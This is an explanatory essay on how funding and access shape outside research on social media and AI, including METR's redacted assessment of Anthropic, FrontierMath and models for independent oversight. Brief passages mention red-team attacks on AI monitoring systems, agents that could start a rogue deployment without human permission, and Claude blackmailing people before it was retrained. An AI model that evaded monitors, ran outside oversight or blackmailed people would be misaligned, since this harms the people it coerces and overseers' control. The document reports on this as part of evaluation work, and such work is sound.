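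One experiment showed how a company's changes to its platform can complicate outside researchers' findings. For about three months around the 2020 US election, some users saw posts in chronological order instead of the order Meta's algorithm would have chosen. Their political attitudes hardly changed, which suggested that the algorithm did little to polarise people. In 2024 Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in a letter to *Science* that Meta had introduced 63 temporary measures around the election to make untrustworthy news less visible. For at least part of the experiment, the academics were therefore comparing the chronological feed with a version of the algorithm that showed less untrustworthy news than usual. The finding may also hold for the ordinary algorithm, but this experiment can't show that.

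Newspapers had reported some of the measures in 2020, so Meta had not kept them all secret. Still, although the academics controlled the text of their paper, they could not stop Meta from changing the algorithm they were testing.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues also criticise the project's limit for statistical significance. In one of its studies, leaving the platform seemed to reduce votes for Donald Trump by 2.6 per cent. If leaving had no real effect, a difference at least this large would turn up by chance only 1.5 per cent of the time, which is below the usual limit of 5 per cent. But the team was testing many outcomes, which makes false alarms more likely. Someone who tests 20 unrelated outcomes at the usual limit has a 64 per cent chance of at least one false alarm, even if there are no real effects. After the team corrected for this, the figure rose to 7.6 per cent, and they treated the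 effect as not significant. Meta's researchers had used a looser limit of 10 per cent in a study of the platform's benefits for well-being, and the effect on votes would have been significant by that standard.

The correction was good practice, and academics with reputations to protect had good reason to want it. The lenient study of benefits is more at fault. Still, someone who reads both papers will think too well of Meta, because favourable findings faced a looser standard than unfavourable ones. Bak-Coleman and colleagues add that such experiments may underestimate harm however researchers analyse them. A few weeks away from a platform may not undo the effects of years on it, and people who leave may still be affected by those around them who stay.

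A company can also take access away. Most social media companies gave researchers extensive data through their APIs in the mid-2010s. Twitter ended free access in 2023, and in 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that many researchers and journalists used to see which posts were spreading.

### Terms of service

Researchers who study a company's product without permission can lose access to it under the company's terms of service. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy, researchers at New York University who were studying political advertisements. Volunteers had installed a browser extension that recorded the advertisements they saw. Facebook said that the project broke its rules against automated data collection and that it had to protect users' privacy under an agreement with the Federal Trade Commission. An official at the commission replied publicly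 that the agreement did not prevent exceptions for research in the public interest.

Something similar has happened in AI. Midjourney banned the account of Reid Southen, a film artist, while he was testing whether its image generator would reproduce frames from copyrighted films. He opened two more accounts to finish the work, and the company banned those too. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues argued that the major developers' terms deter independent safety research because they forbid behaviour that testers have to try, and the companies enforce the terms by suspending accounts. Hundreds of researchers signed an open letter in support.

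The suspensions are documented, but their deterrent effect on research is mostly feared rather than measured, because nobody has counted the tests that researchers decided not to run. Developers also have good reason to suspend people who try to get help with a weapon, and their automated systems can't easily distinguish researchers from those people. OpenAI lets safety researchers appeal, but an appeal is less useful to a doctoral student with a deadline than to an organisation with a contact at the company.

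### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Few organisations have better contacts than METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that studies whether AI developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced systems. Its recent dealings with Anthropic are a good test of whether an evaluator who criticises a company will lose access to it, as many people fear.

In May, METR (2026) published a review of the part of Anthropic's February risk report that dealt with AI doing AI research. METR said the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its models, but METR thought the survey showed little about the overall risk because of its sample size and the framing of its questions.

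Anthropic then gave METR more access. Between 12 August and 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on a new assessment at the company. They held about 15 interviews and took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens (units of model use), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and internal measurements of training progress. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, but METR got more access than it had expected. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

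METR published its results on 5 November. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. METR was far from certain, and would not have been surprised if the pace had been 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The access also let METR compare Anthropic's public statements with its internal ones. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research significantly, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of the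 company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its models in July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, as writing that, from her reading of METR's report and Anthropic's safety policy, the company seemed to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". On 10 November Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models, so the filing doesn't show that METR persuaded the company.

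However, the public has to take much of METR's assessment on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public, and had removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether they mattered to its findings, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It said readers now had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

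Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, agreed that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying that Anthropic had a commercial interest in secrecy and that competitors could use the details to speed up their own research. This is a better reason than the tobacco lawyers had for withholding research under attorney-client privilege, since anyone worried about the speed of AI development should not want to spread instructions for speeding it up. But the same reason could be used to justify many other redactions, including of evidence that embarrasses the company, and outsiders can't check how Anthropic applied it. METR could check, which is a real protection, but it is only one organisation and has an interest in being invited back.

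In the election study, the researchers lacked important information about what they were testing. METR saw much more but could not share it. Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the full case for acceleration is stronger than the one it could publish. He would have liked fewer redactions but thought them worth accepting if the report could not have been published without them.

It is also hard to say whether METR's finding was bad news for Anthropic. A company that is improving its models twice as fast as before looks dangerous to regulators but attractive to investors, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. The episode shows that outside researchers can criticize a company without losing access, but it leaves open what would happen if METR found something that frightened investors too.

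Since October, Anthropic has gone further by announcing what it calls "employee-like access" for a METR team. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) says six of METR's staff now work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. The company can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate, or depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial conditions, but its team is operationally dependent in the ordinary sense, because it needs the company's laptops, tools and building to do its work. Sharing an office may also lead people to see things the same way, though there is no evidence that this has happened here.

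### What METR left out

METR itself provides the clearest evidence that dependence affects what an evaluator says. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. It concluded that these agents could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not make it very hard to shut down.

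The companies had no right to approve this report, and METR considered that a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements. METR's summary of its assessment of the model Claude Mythos 5.1 that September still went through the older process, in which Anthropic could review and edit the draft before METR signed off on the final text. METR (2026) based that assessment mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee.

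METR said its need for strong working relationships had shaped the Frontier Risk Report. It let any company withdraw silently before approving the use of its private information. The report names four participating companies, and readers can't tell whether a fifth withdrew. METR set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, and some interesting supporting details were removed without a note. It tried not to invite comparisons of the companies' capabilities or safety. It also left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to its main conclusions.

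A careful author with no relationships to protect might have cut those claims too. The missing comparisons seem more serious, because a legislator or a customer would probably want to know which company was the most careless. METR stands by its conclusions and deserves credit for a disclosure that few academic authors make about their funders. The disclosure also suggests that self-censorship of this kind is hard to detect from outside, because each decision was small and had a respectable reason.

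One reader commented below the report that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation". That was probably true in the spring. It may be a little less true since September, when Anthropic publicly committed to stronger outside assessment and signed a White House accord in which companies promised to work with independent evaluators. After those promises, Anthropic would find it awkward to stop working with its best-known evaluator.

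METR has also continued to publish unwelcome results. Its staff spent three weeks in March attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and in October a METR employee and one from Redwood Research did the same at OpenAI. They found new vulnerabilities both times, according to METR's *Updates*. But a company can fix a vulnerability and has good reason to want to hear about it. A conclusion that it should stop developing a model would test the relationship more.

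### The evaluators' own money

METR has never taken money from an AI company, and it now also refuses donations made or directed by staff of the leading developers. It used to be less strict. In an undated appeal in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, METR's founder, Beth Barnes, said it was open to gifts from individual employees, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding.

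The stricter rule has not left METR short of money. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. Under the old rule, staff of the companies it evaluates could have supplied nearly half of a sum like that. METR lists foundations, individuals, the UK's AI Security Institute and several pooled funds among its supporters. The pooled funds may leave a gap in the rule, because an AI company employee could give to one without directing the money to METR. METR's full conflict-of-interest policy may address this.

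METR still accepts a significant number of free tokens from the companies, which it uses for evaluations, research and engineering. It could presumably buy tokens with its $71 million, but not access to an unreleased model. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, an essay in an online newsletter, argues that METR's financial independence only moved the problem from money to access. This may be too strong, since an evaluator that can pay its staff without the company's help can at least publish a result that might lead the company not to invite it back.

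### FrontierMath

Money caused a more conventional problem at Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks progress in AI. In November 2024 it released FrontierMath, a benchmark of several hundred very hard mathematical problems that it had commissioned from more than 60 mathematicians. At the time, the best models solved under 2 per cent of them. In December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25 per cent.

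Around the same time, Epoch disclosed that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. Epoch had not told all the mathematicians who wrote the problems about the funding. Unlike its competitors, OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and their solutions. Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's leaders, said that the contract had prevented disclosure until around the launch of o3, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. Carina Hong, then a doctoral student at Stanford, asked six of the mathematicians and reported that most were not sure they would have contributed if they had known about OpenAI's access.

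The secrecy is documented, and it deprived people of a choice about their own work. The worse suspicion, that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems, is unproven. Besiroglu said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to do so, and that Epoch was keeping some problems back to check. When Epoch tested the public version of o3 the following spring, the model scored about 10 per cent, lower than in OpenAI's own test in December. The lower score isn't evidence of cheating, because OpenAI had tested a different model and given it more computing power.

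The conflict of interest affected who could see the FrontierMath problems and who knew about the sponsor, but not the quality of the problems, so a mathematician who checked them would have found nothing wrong. Epoch AI now publishes its larger donations. Its *Funders* page lists at least five grants from Coefficient Giving since March 2025, worth about $34.6 million in total, including $70,000 for FrontierMath. These grants make Epoch much less likely to need a developer's money for its next benchmark, though it relies heavily on one foundation.

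### Donations from company staff

Dependence on one foundation can also be precarious. According to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, Redwood's revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024. The drop is less alarming than it looks, because an organisation may record a large grant in one year and spend it over several, and Redwood has since received $36 million from Coefficient Giving. The founder of Coordinal Research, a smaller safety group, described the field as having "effectively one big funder, and your job is to convince them". He was not neutral, since the funder had just declined to give him $1 million, but a young researcher who hears such stories could well propose work the funder already likes.

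The main concern now is that the big funders' money will increasingly come from shares in AI companies. In January 2026 Anthropic's seven co-founders announced that they would give away 80 per cent of their wealth, which *Who Funds the Watchdogs* estimates at $37.8 billion from their reported stakes. Many other employees also hold shares, and some plan to give to AI safety. Critics describe a loop in which the effective altruism movement sends talented people to AI companies, the companies make them rich, and their donations support the organisations that are supposed to scrutinise those companies. Over time, groups whose work is compatible with Anthropic's plans would grow, while groups that want to stop or constrain the company would struggle. This would be a form of industrial selection, though it would result from sincere donations rather than a company's scheme.

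One reply to the concern about capture is that Anthropic's employees don't all agree, and some may well support its critics. Another is that governments and foundations with no stake in AI companies are also spending more on safety. A third is that people who donate to causes they believe in are not usually accused of capturing them.

The rating organisation SaferAI offers some evidence both for and against the idea that ties to a company bias outside researchers. Its main funder, Jaan Tallinn, led Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021, and an Anthropic researcher advises it on projects that include its ratings. SaferAI consistently ranks Anthropic first among the companies it rates. But it has also downgraded Anthropic three times, to the equivalent of 1.7 out of 5, which a captured organisation would not be expected to do. Both the ranking and the low score might be accurate.

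*Who Funds the Watchdogs* notes that Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the foundation that became Coefficient Giving, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined the company's technical staff in January 2025. It reports no evidence that he has influenced the foundation's grants since then.

The loop is a reasonable prediction, but nobody has confirmed it yet, and most of the money has not arrived. If the critics are right, groups that campaign for binding limits on AI development should grow more slowly over the next few years than groups whose tests and methods companies adopt voluntarily. That result would be ambiguous, though, because donors might just think the second kind of work is better. Stronger evidence would be an organisation that softened its position after its donors' shares became valuable, especially if its staff were willing to say why.

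### Hiring

Over 35 per cent of Anthropic's past fellows have joined the company, or about 70 people if most of its 200 or so fellows have finished. OpenAI's first fellows finish in February 2027, so there is no figure for them yet. A four-month fellowship works partly as a job interview, and presumably everyone involved knows this.

This gives fellows a reason to please their mentors, but it doesn't show that any have withheld a finding. Anthropic hires people for good research and boasts about the blackmail study, so fellows have little reason to think that finding faults in Claude will count against them. They may have more reason to avoid arguing that the company should not release its next model. A fellow who holds that view may not apply, and that selection wouldn't be visible in the company's hiring figures.

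More directly, the companies' hiring takes people away from outside organisations. METR said in its appeal for donations that finding excellent researchers was the main constraint on its work, and that it had to compete for them with AI companies whose pay was rising steeply. But nearly two-thirds of Anthropic's past fellows did not join the company, and some of them now do safety research elsewhere with training that Anthropic paid for.

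No survey seems to have asked AI safety researchers whether they have softened or dropped a paper for fear of losing a job or a grant. The best evidence about careers is about people who already worked for the companies. Timnit Gebru lost her job at Google in 2020 in a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. Bak-Coleman and colleagues say that Google fired her after she refused to retract it, while Google said that it had accepted her resignation. Either way, other researchers at Google could see that they might lose their jobs in such a dispute.

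OpenAI went further and used contracts. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that departing employees had to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, or risk losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance there, refused to sign and expected to lose most of his family's wealth. OpenAI said it had never taken anyone's shares back, and after the report it dropped the clause and released former employees from it. Until then, some of the people who knew most about OpenAI's safety practices had a large financial reason not to discuss them. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for a right to warn the public about AI risks, and six of them signed anonymously.

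These cases show that fear of retaliation can be reasonable, at least for employees. They are weaker evidence about an academic who receives $1,000 of credits or a former fellow with a university job. Such people have less to lose, but because they have never seen the company's internal work, they also know less that they could report.

### Leaving or staying

In October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, called on safety-minded employees to leave the leading companies, in a post titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. Organisations like METR have an obvious reason to welcome this, since METR now has money and needs people who understand how developers train their models. Employees who leave also stop helping the company's reputation. Massachusetts General Hospital barred its scientists from taking the tobacco council's money for much the same reason,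 though nobody had interfered with their research.

One argument for staying at an AI company is that employees can make changes outsiders can't. Anthropic's employees found a way to stop Claude from blackmailing people by retraining it, and nobody outside the company could have put that fix into the product. Sympathetic employees also make outside scrutiny possible. An Anthropic employee proposed METR's attack on the company's monitoring systems. If all such employees left, more people might apply to work at METR, but companies might invite it in less often. Those who stay can also argue that less cautious people would replace them.

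Almost anyone in a questionable job could make that last argument, and it is weaker for people whose rare skills make them hard to replace. Employees who own shares should also be a little suspicious of how convincing they find it. But people who leave are still bound by confidentiality, so a researcher who resigned from Anthropic over the speed of its progress could not publish the evidence that the company redacted from METR's report.

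## Which funding arrangements protect independence?

METR dealt with part of the problem by turning down AI companies' money, but it still needs their permission to examine unreleased models. A sponsor can alter a study's results, select researchers whose methods suit it, influence which questions a field studies, or make outsiders depend on it for things they can't get elsewhere. Most safeguards are partial because a rule that prevents one of these may not prevent the others. The tobacco council, for example, let its grantees publish whatever they found, which protected their results but had no effect on which questions it paid for.

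The arrangement with the best record is a fund that gets half its core money from a regulator and half from the industry, and lets neither choose the studies. But in AI, such a fund would also need some legal right of access to the models to be of much use, because the companies hold them.

### Disclosure

In July 2026 the philosophers of science Cailin O'Connor and Craig Callender published an open letter asking philosophy journals to require authors to disclose industry ties. UC Irvine's *Philosophers call for their journals to require conflict of interest disclosures* (2026) quotes O'Connor, who helped develop the model of industrial distraction, as saying there had been "much, much more connection between industry and philosophy" in the previous five years. Leiter Reports' *An open letter calling for disclosures of conflicts of interest* (2026) reprints part of the proposal. Authors would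 have to declare jobs, consultancies (including unpaid ones), grants, investments, close personal relationships with company employees, and "in-kind access to data or models". That last item would matter most in AI safety, where free credits and early access can be worth more to a researcher than a small grant.

About 170 people had signed by the time O'Connor and Callender explained their reasons in *Time for Philosophy's COI Policies to Grow Up*. They called disclosure an easy first step and probably not the last. Some journals already require it, including Philosophy of Science, whose *Publishing ethics* requires every author to declare competing interests.

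Authors don't always comply with disclosure requirements. In the study of social media research described earlier, Bak-Coleman and colleagues examined 227 articles whose authors had explicitly declared no competing interests, and found a tie covered by the journal's rules in 42 per cent of them. Many of these omissions were probably innocent, since having written a paper with a Microsoft employee three years earlier could count as a tie. About a third of the academic editors also had a tie to one of the four companies, as did about 30 per cent of the reviewers who had agreed to be named, and the published articles disclosed none of these ties. Editors with industry ties handled their own recent co-authors' papers 11 per cent of the time, while the team found no case of an independent editor doing so.

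Even these figures are probably too low. When the team compared some editors' CVs with the public records it had used for authors, the records showed only 14 per cent of the years in which a company had funded an editor. In their 2025 paper, Bak-Coleman and colleagues also noted that Meta had publicly named more than a thousand recipients of its awards and fellowships, while only 472 papers by independent academics acknowledged its money. This evidence is weaker because it compares people with papers. They also found authors who named a company as their funder but declared no competing interests in the same article, which looks more like confusion than concealment. Bak-Coleman wants journals to audit the social media research they have published and correct the record, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Nearly one-third of social media research has undisclosed ties to industry* (2026).

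Medicine has a better way of catching omissions. American law makes drug and device companies report their payments to doctors in a register that anyone can search. *Extent, transparency and impact of industry funding for pelvic mesh research* used the register to check 56 articles about a surgical implant that had injured many patients. At least one author had received industry money in 53 of them, and in 47 of those the authors had not declared it. Over a third of the authors had undeclared support of less than $1,000, and OpenAI's Researcher Access Program gives about $1,000 in credits. AI developers could voluntarily publish lists of everyone who receives their money, credits or early access, and these would be more reliable than researchers' memories.

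One objection to disclosure is that it discredits good work. *When Do Doctors Discount Clinical Trial Results?* (Darrow, 2012) describes an experiment in which 269 doctors read invented summaries of drug trials. They were less willing to believe and act on a trial if a drug company had paid for it, even when it was large and well designed. But *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes* found that disclosure had no significant effect on how credible Dutch psychiatrists considered a summary, and *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts* found no evidence of a large effect on general practitioners.

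The most realistic test supports the opposite objection, that disclosure changes very little. John, Loewenstein and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review*, ran a randomised trial at a leading journal of emergency medicine. For each manuscript, some reviewers saw the authors' declarations and others did not. Their average ratings were 2.74 and 2.70 out of 5. Where the authors had declared a conflict, the informed reviewers gave slightly higher ratings (2.96 against 2.85), though this could be due to chance. The reviewers thought that conflicts of interest were important and that they could correct for them. John and colleagues suspect that the earlier experiments exaggerated the effect of disclosure, because doctors who read several invented summaries in a row notice the funding and know which answer is expected.

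The reviewers weren't obviously wrong. If a company has biased a field by funding some accurate studies and not others, no single study may have a flaw to mark down. Disclosures are most needed by people tracking what a whole field has studied and who paid for it. A searchable database would be far more useful to them than a sentence at the end of each article. Bak-Coleman's team recommends one, as do Gilmore, Barry and Fabbri (2025) in *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress*.

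The philosopher Victor Kumar accepts the case for disclosure but thinks the letter overlooks larger biases. In *Philosophy's Alignment Problem*, Kumar (2026) argues that most work in AI ethics is hostile to AI, partly because journals prefer criticism, so a few funded enthusiasts hardly skew the literature. He gives no count of this work, and he discloses that the John Templeton Foundation supported his essay. Callender replied in the comments on O'Connor and Callender's post that a small minority can have a lot of influence outside the journals, as a handful of climate sceptics did in Congress. This seems right, but a legislator who relies on a funded philosopher is unlikely to have read the footnotes where the funding is disclosed.

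Kumar also fears that journals will use the disclosures to decide whom to exclude. Callender said he and O'Connor were asking only for transparency, though he thinks some industries, such as tobacco, deserve harsher treatment. Patrick Lin, a philosopher who signed the letter, was more worried about paperwork, since academics may not know who paid for every conference trip they have taken in 20 years.

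### The Health Effects Institute

In the late 1970s, American carmakers and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) needed research on exhaust fumes that both could trust. In 1980 they set up the Health Effects Institute, a nonprofit in Boston. The EPA's *Grantee Research Project Results* says the agency provides half of the institute's core funds, and the institute's *HEI Sponsors* says the worldwide motor vehicle industry provides the other half.

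The sponsors have a say at the start of the process and very little afterwards. The steps below come from a Health Effects Institute presentation and a grant description on HigherGov, a website that tracks government awards.

1. The head of the EPA and the main industry sponsors agree on the members of the board.
2. The board appoints a research committee and a separate review committee, without asking the sponsors to approve the members.
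3. The institute consults the EPA, industry and others about what research they need, and writes a strategic plan.
4. The research committee invites proposals, chooses among them competitively, and oversees the work.
5. The review committee examines the finished study.
6. The institute publishes all results, positive and negative, together with the review committee's commentary.

The tobacco council also let outside scientists choose its ordinary grants. But its sponsors all wanted the same answer. A regulator and a carmaker usually want different answers, so each has a reason to object if the other tries to influence a study. Using separate committees to choose and review research also means that nobody judges a project they picked.

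The institute's best-known test was a dispute over soot. In 1993 Douglas Dockery and his colleagues at Harvard published a study that had followed about 8,000 adults in six American cities for 14 to 16 years. After allowing for smoking and other risks, they found that the death rate was 26 per cent higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted. The EPA relied on this study, and on a larger one using American Cancer Society data, when it set new limits on fine particles in 1997. Industry groups and members of Congress demanded the raw data. Harvard refused to publish it because it had promised the participants confidentiality, but agreed to let the institute arrange an independent reanalysis.

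The institute chose a team under Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa. The team checked the data against the original records, repeated the Harvard calculations, and tried other statistical methods and possible explanations. In 2000 it reported an excess of 28 per cent, compared with Harvard's 26, and the link between fine particles and deaths survived most of the alternative analyses. However, the risk seemed greater for people with less education, and in the Cancer Society data sulphur dioxide was also associated with deaths.

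Carmakers had therefore helped pay for a study that strengthened the case for regulating pollution. This is only one case, and it didn't end the political dispute, since in 2018 the EPA itself proposed restricting the use of studies whose underlying data were not public. But it is a useful precedent for checking evidence that a company can't safely publish. Readers of METR's report on Anthropic have to trust METR about the redacted material. A second team, chosen by a body that companies and a government jointly fund, could check METR's conclusions against that material without releasing it.

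The institute protects results and selection better than it protects the agenda. Sponsors advise on the strategic plan, so a question that neither the government nor the carmakers want to raise could go unstudied. Careful review is also slow. Six years after the institute opened, GAO's *Air Quality Standards*, a 1986 review by Congress's auditors, counted only four completed projects and 49 under way at an estimated cost of $15 million. A study of an AI model could easily take longer than the model stays in use.

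Finding a second sponsor with different interests is a more serious difficulty. The AI Safety Fund pools money from several companies and philanthropists, but the companies' own industry body now runs it. The Alignment Project, in which a British government institute chooses the grants, is closer to the Boston model. However, a government that hopes AI companies will invest in its country or help it stay ahead of China may want much the same findings as the companies.

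### A foundation with one donor

The Foundation for a Smoke-Free World was also a nonprofit legally separate from its sponsor. Philip Morris International set it up in 2017 and promised it about $80 million a year for 12 years. Its first president, Derek Yach, had helped develop the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty. The WHO nevertheless advised governments not to work with the foundation, and the deans of many American and Canadian schools of public health said they would not take its money.

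Tobacco Tactics' *Influencing Science Case Studies* describes Philip Morris International as the foundation's only funder. The University of Bath research group that runs the Tobacco Tactics website concluded that the foundation worked as a scientific lobby group for the tobacco industry. The group campaigns against the industry, so it isn't neutral, but it also documented that some grantees had failed to declare the foundation's money when they published research on tobacco. Journals have retracted some papers over this kind of undeclared tobacco funding, though the retractions don't show that the findings were false.

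In 2023 the foundation announced that it would take no more money from the company after a final grant of $122.5 million, and it later changed its name. By then its reputation had made it hard for other scientists to work with it, regardless of the quality of its research.

Unlike the Health Effects Institute, the foundation had no sponsor that would gain from an unwelcome result, and its future income depended on a company that sold the products its grantees studied. The number of donors is only part of the difference, since five cigarette companies had paid for most of the old tobacco council. Company fellowships in AI safety, like the foundation, have a single sponsor. Nobody has shown that they behave like a lobby group, but their independence depends more on the sponsor's restraint than on their structure.

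### Levies, public grants and lotteries

Gilmore and colleagues favour a tax on the industry, with an independent body spending the proceeds. California has done this since voters approved a 25-cent tax on each packet of cigarettes in 1988. The University of California administers a programme that uses part of the revenue to fund research on tobacco-related disease. Under a tax, a company can't stop paying because it dislikes a finding or present its payments as generosity.

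A small levy on AI companies could raise a lot of money. Bak-Coleman and colleagues report that Meta spent $43.8 billion on research and development in 2024, while the federal government spent $267 million on grants to study misinformation and disinformation over the whole Biden administration. A levy of 0.1 per cent on Meta's research and development budget alone would raise about $44 million a year, roughly two-thirds of the government's average annual spending on those grants. But a levy would need legislation, which the industry would probably oppose, and politicians could redirect the money or influence the research themselves.

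A public funding agency can also repeat the industry's choices. In Holman and Bruner's simulation, the agency did so unless it disregarded company-funded work. A real agency would find company-funded work hard to identify.

A simpler method is to hide the applicants' names and publication records from the judges, at least at first. The agency then ignores all past papers, company-funded or not, so it doesn't need to know who paid for them. New Zealand's Health Research Council has done this since 2013 for its Explorer Grants, which provide NZ$150,000 each for unusual ideas. A panel reads short anonymous proposals and decides only whether each is good enough. The council then draws the winners at random from those that pass.

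Other funders have tried similar lotteries. Germany's Volkswagen Foundation picked some winners of its "Experiment!" grants by lot. The British Academy began doing so for its small research grants in 2022 and reported that the awards reached a wider range of researchers and universities. In a survey of applicants for the New Zealand grants, 63 per cent thought a lottery acceptable for that scheme, but only 40 per cent thought it acceptable for other kinds of grant.

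The evidence on whether a lottery resists company influence comes from Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto's simulation, since none of these funders was testing that. In the simulation, random funding slowed a company's influence but didn't always stop it. A lottery also can't fund studies that nobody proposes, and a panel with narrow tastes could still exclude unfamiliar methods before the draw.

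Lotteries would also make the effect of funding much easier to measure. Comparing narrow winners with narrow losers leaves researchers with very few people to study. If a fellowship drew its winners at random from all the applicants it considered good enough, researchers could fairly compare all the winners with all the losers in the draw. A developer that believed its money did not change what people studied could test that belief relatively cheaply this way.

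### Access by right

Neutral funding doesn't help researchers who lack access to what they want to study. Facebook agreed to share data with academics through a voluntary scheme called Social Science One. According to Bak-Coleman and colleagues, the academics waited almost two years for the data. After several papers had been published, they discovered that it omitted nearly half of the users whose political preferences were known. There is no sign that Facebook did this on purpose, but outsiders had no other data to check it against. *Commercial Determinants of Replication Infeasibility in Computational Social Science* (Matias, Waldrip and Lazer, 2026) found that studies had a much higher potential for replication if they relied on APIs, automated collection of public pages, or nonprofit platforms.

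The least demanding form of access is a safe harbour, a promise not to punish people for testing a product in good faith. After Midjourney suspended a researcher's accounts, Longpre and colleagues wrote an open letter and asked AI developers for two such promises. The first was not to sue researchers who follow accepted rules for reporting flaws. The second was not to close their accounts, with someone independent of the company helping to decide who counts as a genuine researcher.

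American law gives only part of this protection. Since 2022 the Justice Department's policy has been not to prosecute good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law. But that policy doesn't prevent private lawsuits or account suspensions, and a test of whether a chatbot flatters its users may not count as security research. In 2024 the Copyright Office declined to recommend an exemption for research on AI's trustworthiness, largely because the obstacles researchers described came from companies' terms of service, not copyright law.

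The European Union's Digital Services Act goes further for social media. To study risks to society such as harm to minors, researchers can ask for internal data from any online platform or search engine with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, keep the data secure and publish their results free of charge. A national regulator, not the company, decides whether they qualify. If a request would endanger security or trade secrets, the company can ask for changes to it.

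The procedure for internal data opened only in October 2025, so it has had little time to produce research. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data, which the law also covers. Delays and faulty data could still be a problem, as they were in Social Science One. The law applies to platforms and search engines, so it covers a chatbot only if the Commission designates it as one or the other.

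The EU's AI Act lets the Commission test the most capable general-purpose models or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission's powers to enforce the rules for these models date from August 2026. The Act gives academics no equivalent of the right to request platform data, but a voluntary code of practice under it fills some of the gap. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter promise to give outside evaluators adequate free access to their models, although the companies set the criteria for choosing the evaluators. They also promise not to retaliate legally or technically against those who test responsibly and publish what they find. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and Meta refused.

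California's law on the most capable AI models, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to disclose how much they used outside evaluators. It also protects employees who report serious dangers, but it doesn't give outsiders the right to test models. METR's access to Anthropic's offices goes well beyond what the law requires, and Anthropic could end it.

Wider access is risky because a researcher who can examine an unreleased model might leak its design, or details that help competitors build more capable models faster. Bak-Coleman and colleagues suggest secure "clean rooms" like those that hold American census data, where approved researchers can analyse sensitive records without taking copies. An independent board would decide who gets in. This could work for AI, though the researchers would still need someone other than the company to pay their salaries.

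### Refusing the money

Some universities and journals decided that no safeguard could make tobacco money acceptable. Callender reports in *When Is It Okay to Ban Research (Funding)?* that Harvard's schools of public health and medicine banned it in 2002 and 2004, and that Johns Hopkins and Ohio State followed. *PLoS Medicine* stopped considering tobacco-funded papers in 2010, and the *BMJ* did the same in 2013. Gilmore and colleagues add that some research funders won't support scientists who also take tobacco money, and that some professional societies keep the industry out of their conferences.

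Most universities have no ban on tobacco funding. The University of California's academic council rejected one by 43 votes to 4 in 2007, on the grounds that it would violate academic freedom. The university instead put tobacco grants through a special review.

Callender thinks this gets academic freedom backwards. His main argument is that academic freedom exists to protect inquiry from outside pressure, so scientists can't consistently use it to defend money from companies that set out to corrupt inquiry. He also argues that a ban on one funder leaves scientists free to choose their topics, though he admits that this freedom means less when research is expensive. Universities already restrict funding for other reasons. Several stopped taking new money from the Chinese company Huawei in 2019, and some refuse classified research because researchers can't publish it.

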